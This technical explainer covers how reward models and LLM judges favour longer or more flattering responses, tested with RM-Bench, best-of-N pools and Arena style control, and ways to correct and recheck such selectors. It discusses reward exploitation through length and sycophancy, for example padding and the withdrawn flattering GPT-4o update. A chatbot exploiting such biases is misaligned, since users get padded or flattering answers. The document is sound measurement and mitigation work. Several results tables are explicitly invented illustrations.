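Skew is more reliable than miscalibration here, because the three raters rarely all agreed on a pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3. Three people choosing by coin flip would be unanimous a quarter of the time and average 75%. The raters averaged slightly less, at 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. The reward models' miscalibration of 40.6% on sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about the models, since three other raters might have reached a different majority verdict on a given pair.

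The overall rates are less sensitive to this problem. For length, 89 pairs remained after the researchers removed ties and split votes, so the human figure has a standard error of about 5 points. Neither people's preference for the shorter version nor the 26-point gap is likely to be due to chance.

Some of the longer versions added information as well as words. In the paper's example, the short answer lists improved heart health, stronger muscles and reduced stress as benefits of exercise. The long one adds jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, even though the editor had been told to make the answer longer and change nothing else. People therefore need to check the edits. The extra detail should have helped the longer versions, so people might like pure padding even less.

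### Crossing correctness with style

An edit test shows whether a selector responds to style when the content is the same. *RM-Bench* tests whether style can outweigh correctness. For each of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code, it has a better and a worse response, each in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown formatting.

To make the worse responses for general knowledge, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several GPT-4o answers and used known solutions or automatic tests to find a right one and a wrong one. For safety, the worse response either helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

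Some errors involve only one word. One correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, while the wrong version says quantum entanglement. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

Pairing each better response with each worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three easy pairs the better response is more elaborate, in the three normal pairs the styles match, and in the three hard pairs the worse response is more elaborate. If every more elaborate version is also longer, the length rule is always right on the easy pairs and always wrong on the hard ones. It gets about half of the normal pairs right, so it averages about 50%, the same as random choice. The scores in the table come from *RM-Bench* for the 2024 model and from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) for the others.

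| Selector | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length rule (approximate) | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best in 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| The same, with more training data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

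The gap between easy and hard pairs was 42 points for the best model of 2024 and 4 points for the best later one. Model size can't explain the smaller gap, because the 2024 model and the two strongest later ones are all built on Llama 3.1 8B. The later models learned from 26 million selected preference pairs. An LLM judge can also do well on the benchmark. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% for its judge built on Qwen3.5-27B. The average weights the three kinds of pair equally, so this judge must be right on at least 74.5% of the hard pairs.

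Many older reward models did worse than chance when style and correctness conflicted. Newer ones do better than chance, though small ones only slightly. The benchmark's prompts come from public datasets, so a selector may be less accurate on the prompts its developer cares about.

The crossing also has flaws. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarizing the detailed ones, so they can lose useful content. In the general knowledge part, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, so even the normal pairs don't fully match in length. The benchmark doesn't vary tone. A developer could test tone by writing cool, neutral and warm versions of right and wrong answers, all of equal length, then comparing each right version with each wrong one and scoring the nine comparisons in the same way.

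### Choosing from larger pools

In best-of-N selection, a weak preference for length has more effect as the number of candidates grows. Suppose scores and log lengths are normally distributed among the responses to a prompt, with a correlation of 0.3. With 8 candidates, the log length of the longest response is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and that of the highest-scoring response is 0.43 above the mean (0.3 × 1.42). With 64 candidates, these figures rise to 2.34 and 0.70.

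A pool test measures this effect and shows whether it does harm. For each prompt, a chatbot writes a fixed pool of, say, 64 responses. The selector, the length rule, the positive-tone rule and random choice each pick one from the same pool. The analyst checks whether the chosen responses are correct, using automatic tests for code and known answers for mathematics. Another LLM judge would be a poor check because it might share the selector's biases.

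One pool is enough for every smaller value of N. If the selector ranks M candidates from worst to best, the candidate in place k is the best of a random subset of N with probability

C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four candidates and subsets of two, the top candidate wins in 3 of the 6 subsets, the next in 2 and the third in 1. Weighting each candidate's correctness, length and tone by these probabilities gives exact averages for the pool, with no need to draw random subsets.

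The table shows an invented result. The last column gives the length of the selector's choice relative to the average candidate.

| N | At least one correct | Random choice | Length rule | Positive-tone rule | Selector | Relative length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 70% | 40% | 43% | 41% | 52% | 1.10 |
| 16 | 85% | 40% | 42% | 40% | 57% | 1.25 |
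| 64 | 92% | 40% | 38% | 38% | 54% | 1.50 |

The selector clearly detects correct answers, since it beats the length rule by 15 points with 16 candidates. But between 16 and 64 candidates, its accuracy falls and the answers it chooses get much longer. It is probably picking long wrong answers that smaller pools rarely contained. The developer could stop at 16 candidates or correct the selector for length.

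The selected responses may get longer because correct answers are longer, so their length can be compared with the average length of the correct candidates. If the correct candidates are only 5% longer than the average candidate, a preference for correct answers can't explain choices that are 50% longer. Tone should be plotted in the same way, since a selector could drift towards the kind of flattery that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update.

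*Skywork-Reward-V2* tested eight reward models with best-of-N selection on five tasks from a correctness benchmark. All of them kept improving as N grew, except for one small model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These results measure only correctness, so they don't show whether the chosen answers also became longer or more positive.

### The length-only experiments of 2023

Singhal and colleagues showed how well length can do as a selector and as a training signal. They started with models that had learned to follow instructions but had no training on preferences. Besides picking the longest of eight responses, they trained the starting model by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on length:

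reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The length-only reward is highest when a response reaches the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. The researchers compared training on this reward with ordinary training on a learned reward model. Both kinds of training included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and the researchers also tried the length-only reward without the penalty.

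The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of the starting model and, in brackets, their average length in tokens. The starting model's responses averaged 100, 203 and 59 tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
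| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on a learned reward model. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts, so its standard error is about 2.2 points, and the two methods differ by no more than that. Picking the longest response worked less well, and was significantly better than the starting model only on Stack Exchange.

Twelve language models simulating annotators judged the responses, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may favour length themselves. That bias can't explain the whole result, because on WebGPT the length-only reward produced shorter responses than picking the longest of eight, yet they won more often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

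They also measured how much of the gain in reward came from longer responses. They sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained within the bands, and the rest came from a shift to longer responses. The share within bands was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because training lengthened the responses so much that few bands contained many responses from both before and after training. With a stronger penalty, which kept length closer to the original, the WebGPT share was 15%.

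Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward models of the time didn't convincingly outperform simple heuristics. Later work limits this conclusion. Reber and colleagues' results suggest that comparisons across responses of different lengths exaggerate how much reward models respond to length itself, and a selector that relied mainly on length couldn't be right on 93.5% of the hard pairs in *RM-Bench*. Neither study repeated the training experiment, so a developer who claims that a new reward model improves a chatbot should still train a second copy of the chatbot with length alone as the reward, then compare the two using human judges or tests of correctness.

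## Correcting for length and tone, and checking the correction

Anyone who corrects a selector for length or tone first has to decide how much of that influence to remove. They could remove all of it, only the part that exceeds people's own preference, or an amount that depends on the question.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang call length, tone and sycophancy "shortcuts" and argue for a reward that doesn't change when only these change. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, also want scores to depend on meaning alone. This is the right goal for padding, but a method that removes every correlation between score and length also removes credit for useful detail. Zhao and colleagues, whose method pushes this correlation towards zero, say it is an open question whether people's preferences are independent of length.

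Removing only the excess gives the best match with people's choices, including their mistakes. For selector A in "Testing a learned selector on existing preference pairs", the best correction removes half of its bonus for longer responses and raises its accuracy from 68% to 69%. Correcting further, until A is equally accurate whether people chose the longer or the shorter response, would lower its accuracy to about 67.5%.

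Bu and colleagues would let the influence of length depend on the question. Cai, Zhu and colleagues add that when a user asks for a certain length, matching it is part of the response's quality (*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, 2025).

How much a selector should favor longer responses depends on its purpose. A selector meant to predict votes should favor them as much as voters do, while one meant to find correct answers should favor them only where they are more likely to be correct.

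### Adjusting a ranking

Chatbot Arena's style control adjusts the ranking of chatbots without changing any votes. It adds style features to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + Σ γₖzₖ))]

Here β_A and β_B are the chatbots' strengths, zₖ is the normalized relative difference between the two responses in feature k, and γₖ is that feature's weight. The ranking uses only the strengths, so a chatbot that wins mainly by writing more gets less credit for its wins.

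LMSYS fitted this model with length and three kinds of formatting, then refitted it with some of the features left out.

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, an advantage of one standard deviation in length raises a 50% chance of winning to 56%, and the same advantage in lists raises it to 51%. When the model omits length, the weight for lists is more than three times as large, probably because long responses tend to contain more lists.

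The next table shows how some overall ranks changed. Chatbots with similar scores share a rank.

| Chatbot | Original rank | Length control | Formatting control | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus further in the ranking than controlling for length did, although length has by far the largest weight. A chatbot's change in rank depends on both the weights and how much its style differs from its rivals'.

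Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who developed the method, warn in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that their analysis is observational. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make a chatbot's answer both longer and better. The regression may attribute some of that improvement to length and rank the chatbot too low. They hoped to run randomized trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

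LMArena later added tone and emoji to the model, as described in "Why positive and flattering responses win". The same votes can give very different ranks, so anyone who quotes an Arena rank should say whether it includes style control and for which features.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) makes a similar adjustment for an LLM judge that compares each chatbot's responses with those of a fixed baseline chatbot. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the benchmark fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the instruction, the chatbot and the difference in length between the two responses. Setting the length difference to zero gives a predicted win rate at equal length. Hu and colleagues instead compared actual answers of similar length.

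Suppose that, for an average instruction, a chatbot's own strength contributes 0.10 to the log-odds of winning and its longer responses contribute 0.38. Its predicted win rate is 1 / (1 + e^−0.48), or 62%. At equal length only the 0.10 remains, and the win rate falls to 52%.

The adjustment can also raise a win rate. One chatbot that Kim and colleagues trained had an average response length of 2,048, and the adjustment lowered its win rate from 28.5% to 19.0%. Another had an average length of 1,118, and its win rate rose from 32.6% to 37.2%.

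According to *RainbowPO*, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking reflected any preference voters had for length. The closer match suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had favoured long responses more than Arena voters did.

### Balancing the training data

Reward models need a separate correction, because a better ranking doesn't help them choose between two responses. One way to correct a reward model is to balance its training data, as Singhal and colleagues did. They grouped pairs of responses by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the preferred response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. If the preferred response was 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would discard 100 of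 the 300.

The table shows the results, with the length rule's accuracy for comparison. The correlation is between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Length rule | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
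| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the balanced model was less accurate than the length rule. The smaller training set probably isn't the main reason, because balancing would have to discard at least 11% of WebGPT's pairs and 26% of RLCD's, yet accuracy fell further on WebGPT.

On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most training pairs, and that their most confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to follow the length rule. They suggest that a small set of easy pairs may lead a model to rely on length even when the full dataset is balanced.

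A less accurate reward model didn't always produce a worse chatbot. On Stack Exchange, the chatbot trained with the balanced reward model wrote responses averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated annotators preferred them 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred the responses from balanced training only 44% of the time.

Adding mismatched pairs to the data had a smaller downside. In these pairs, the reward model had to score a rejected response to the right prompt above a chosen response to a different prompt. Relevance to the prompt helps the model judge such pairs, while length rarely does. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

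### Separate scores for length and quality

*ODIN* (2024) splits the reward into two scores. One part of the model, called the length head, learns the portion of people's preferences that correlates with response length, and a quality head learns the rest. Training pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero. Developers then discard the length head and train the chatbot with the quality score alone.

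In "Preference data, selectors and the two simple rules", a reward model gave the long reply about 1900 a score of 1.2 and the short one 0.4. Suppose the long reply's 1.2 consists of 0.5 for quality and 0.7 for length, and the short reply's 0.4 consists of 0.6 for quality and −0.2 for length. The long reply then scores higher overall only because of its length, since the short reply has the higher quality score.

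Bu and colleagues add a third head that reads only the prompt and decides how much of the length score to restore:

score = quality + (weight for this prompt × length score)

They compared this adaptive method with balancing and ODIN on WebGPT, using the "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" pairs described in "Why longer responses win".

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs |
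| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs, and they lost more accuracy there than they gained on the other pairs. The adaptive model kept more of the useful influence of length, but its one-point gain over the ordinary model is small and is given without a standard error.

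When GPT-4o compared chatbots trained with these models against one trained with the ordinary model, the adaptive version won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. ODIN's version won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced version won 25% and lost 45%. Some of this may reflect a bias in GPT-4o toward longer responses, since the balanced version's responses averaged 125 tokens and the adaptive version's averaged 228.

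### Estimating the length effect and removing it

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward. If the effect of length flattens as responses get longer, as Zhao and colleagues found, this penalizes long responses too much. Suppose length adds one point to the reward of both a 100-token response and a 300-token response. A penalty of 0.01 points per token corrects the first exactly but takes three points from the second, leaving it two points too low.

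Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained reward model's scores without changing the model. Zhao and colleagues describe a version by Huang and colleagues (2025) that fits a line to the scores of responses with similar lengths and uses it to estimate how much of each score comes from length. Suppose a 300-token response scores 2.0 and the line gives 1.6 at that length, while a 100-token response scores 1.2 and the line gives 0.6. Subtracting these estimates leaves scores of 0.4 and 0.6, so the shorter response wins. If longer responses really are better on average, the subtraction also removes that advantage.

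Zhao and colleagues fit a curve and use it to retrain the reward model instead of subtracting the curve directly. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. In the final stage, they train the reward model to match people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the network can follow changes in the bias.

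They compared this method with a fixed penalty and ODIN on HH-RLHF. "Longer" and "shorter" refer to the response that people chose.

| Correction | Qwen, all | Qwen, longer | Qwen, shorter | Gemma, all | Gemma, longer | Gemma, shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
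| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The fitted curve nearly equalized the two groups with almost no loss of overall accuracy. For Qwen, the correction seems to have changed only how much the model favours length. Under the normal-distribution assumption used for selectors A and B, Qwen's ability to tell the two groups of pairs apart did not change, while Gemma's improved slightly.

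The corrected models also did better in best-of-N selection with eight candidates. With the Qwen reward model, the length-controlled win rate against the starting chatbot rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, and the average response length fell from 148 to 125 tokens. With Gemma, the win rate rose from 62.9% to 66.7%, and the average length fell from 179 to 123 tokens. The win rates without length control also rose by two to three points.

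### Training on altered prompts and responses

Response-conditioned training keeps the response the same and changes the prompt. Suppose the 22-word reply about 1900 is the chosen response. Cai and colleagues would add a limit that it breaks, such as "10 words or less", and train the reward model to score the reply higher with the original prompt than with the limit. For the rejected 72-word reply, they would add a limit that it meets, such as "100 words or less", and train the model to score the reply higher with the limit than without it. Because each comparison uses the same response twice, the model can't rely on a preference for longer responses and has to check the length against the request.

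Their ordinary reward models barely used the prompt. The models' accuracy on the original test pairs was 56% to 64%, while the length rule would score about 60%. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", the models scored 58% to 65% and made the same choice as before in at least 88% of pairs.

Cai and colleagues tested the correction by having GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the better response longer and once with it shorter, so the length rule is right on exactly half of the rewritten pairs. Across six base models, accuracy was 54% to 61% for ordinary reward models, 56% to 68% for ODIN and 70% to 73% for response-conditioned training. Response-conditioned training roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and they tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

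Kim and colleagues instead alter the responses to make counterfactual pairs. In the example about 1900, they would shorten the 72-word reply to 22 words without changing its meaning. If a reward model preferred the long reply before it was shortened but prefers the original short reply afterward, they take this as a sign that length drove the first choice. They then train the model to prefer the original short reply over the shortened one. They also train it to prefer a response over a version of the same length with worse content.

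They applied this to 49,861 pairs in which the preferred response was longer. For 47% of the pairs, changing the length reversed the choice in more than half of the comparisons, and these pairs supplied the new training data.

Retraining raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is about chance, on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the much shorter response. The retrained model was also close to chance on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

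| RewardBench category | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Chat Hard | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Average | 48.6% | 50.6% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance. The average benchmark score did rise, but a reward model that chose at random would score about the same in every row. A chatbot trained with their reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for one trained with the original reward model. It is unclear how a reward model with such weak benchmark scores produced this gain.

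### Correcting for tone as well

Ye, Zheng and Zhang correct for several features at once. They measure length, variety of vocabulary and sentiment with simple rules, and have GPT-4o rate sycophancy from 0 to 10. During training, they penalize any correlation between these measures and the reward. They also require a larger gap in score when two responses have similar measures, which gives more weight to pairs that length and tone do little to distinguish.

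The corrected reward model averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary model of the same size. But it did no better than an uncorrected model on the hard pairs in *RM-Bench*, so the gain doesn't show that it can pick the better response when the worse one has a more elaborate style.

The measures used in training also include GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness. Removing all correlation with helpfulness would remove much of what a reward model is supposed to reward. Correcting for tone causes the same problem if the tone measure counts corrections as negative or deserved praise as flattery. Checking what each measure captures before penalizing it can help avoid this.

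### How a correction fails

A correction can penalize long responses that deserve to win, as balancing and ODIN did in the comparison by Bu and colleagues. It can also reverse the bias. After balancing, the correlation with length was slightly negative on both WebGPT and Stack Exchange. The chatbot that Bu and colleagues trained with balancing wrote an average of 125 tokens, down from 198 before any preference training.

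The selector may also rely on another feature that is correlated with length. In Arena's regression, the weight for lists more than tripled when length was left out. A selector that can no longer use length could recover some of the effect of length by counting lists, or by favouring the extra warm phrases that long responses often contain. Its choices might then have a near-zero correlation with length but still depend on style.

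A correction can create a bias that the original model didn't have. When Cai and colleagues trained a reward model with only the length limits that chosen responses broke, it learned to give lower scores whenever a prompt contained a length limit, even if the response met it. Accuracy on the rewritten pairs fell to between 50% and 58%. Training with only the limits that rejected responses met also created a new bias, and avoiding the problem required both kinds of pair.

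### Rechecking the selector

The recheck starts by comparing the selector's accuracy before and after the correction, separately for pairs where people chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter one. The selector should also choose between plain and bulleted versions of the same content, to test a feature that the correction didn't target. The table shows invented results for selector A on the same 1,000 pairs as before.

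| Selector A | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen | All pairs | Picks the bulleted version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before correction | 90% | 35% | 68% | 60% |
| Excess length preference removed | 82% | 50% | 69% | 60% |
| Bias reversed | 53% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Knowledge of content lost | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bias moved to formatting | 82% | 50% | 69% | 80% |

Accuracy on shorter-chosen pairs rises in every corrected version, including the one that chooses at random, so a rise alone isn't evidence that a correction worked. The second and last rows have identical accuracies and differ only in the formatting test, so a developer who tested only length would miss the new bias.

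Before making the correction, the developer should choose which untargeted features to check, including those that tend to accompany length, such as lists, headings and warm phrases. If the correction targeted only length, the developer can check tone with the positive-tone rule's conflict pairs and the tone edits in "Testing a selector with edited responses and larger pools". The edited responses should come from an editor not used in the correction, because the selector may have learned to recognize the style of any editor that was.

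Swapping the prompts, as Cai and colleagues did, is another easy check. If a corrected selector's accuracy hardly falls when each pair of responses appears with an unrelated prompt, the selector is still scoring responses without regard to the question. The developer should also repeat the best-of-N test with the largest pool the selector will face in use, because Lamparth and colleagues found that a length bias could return in best-of-N selection after it had disappeared from the test set.
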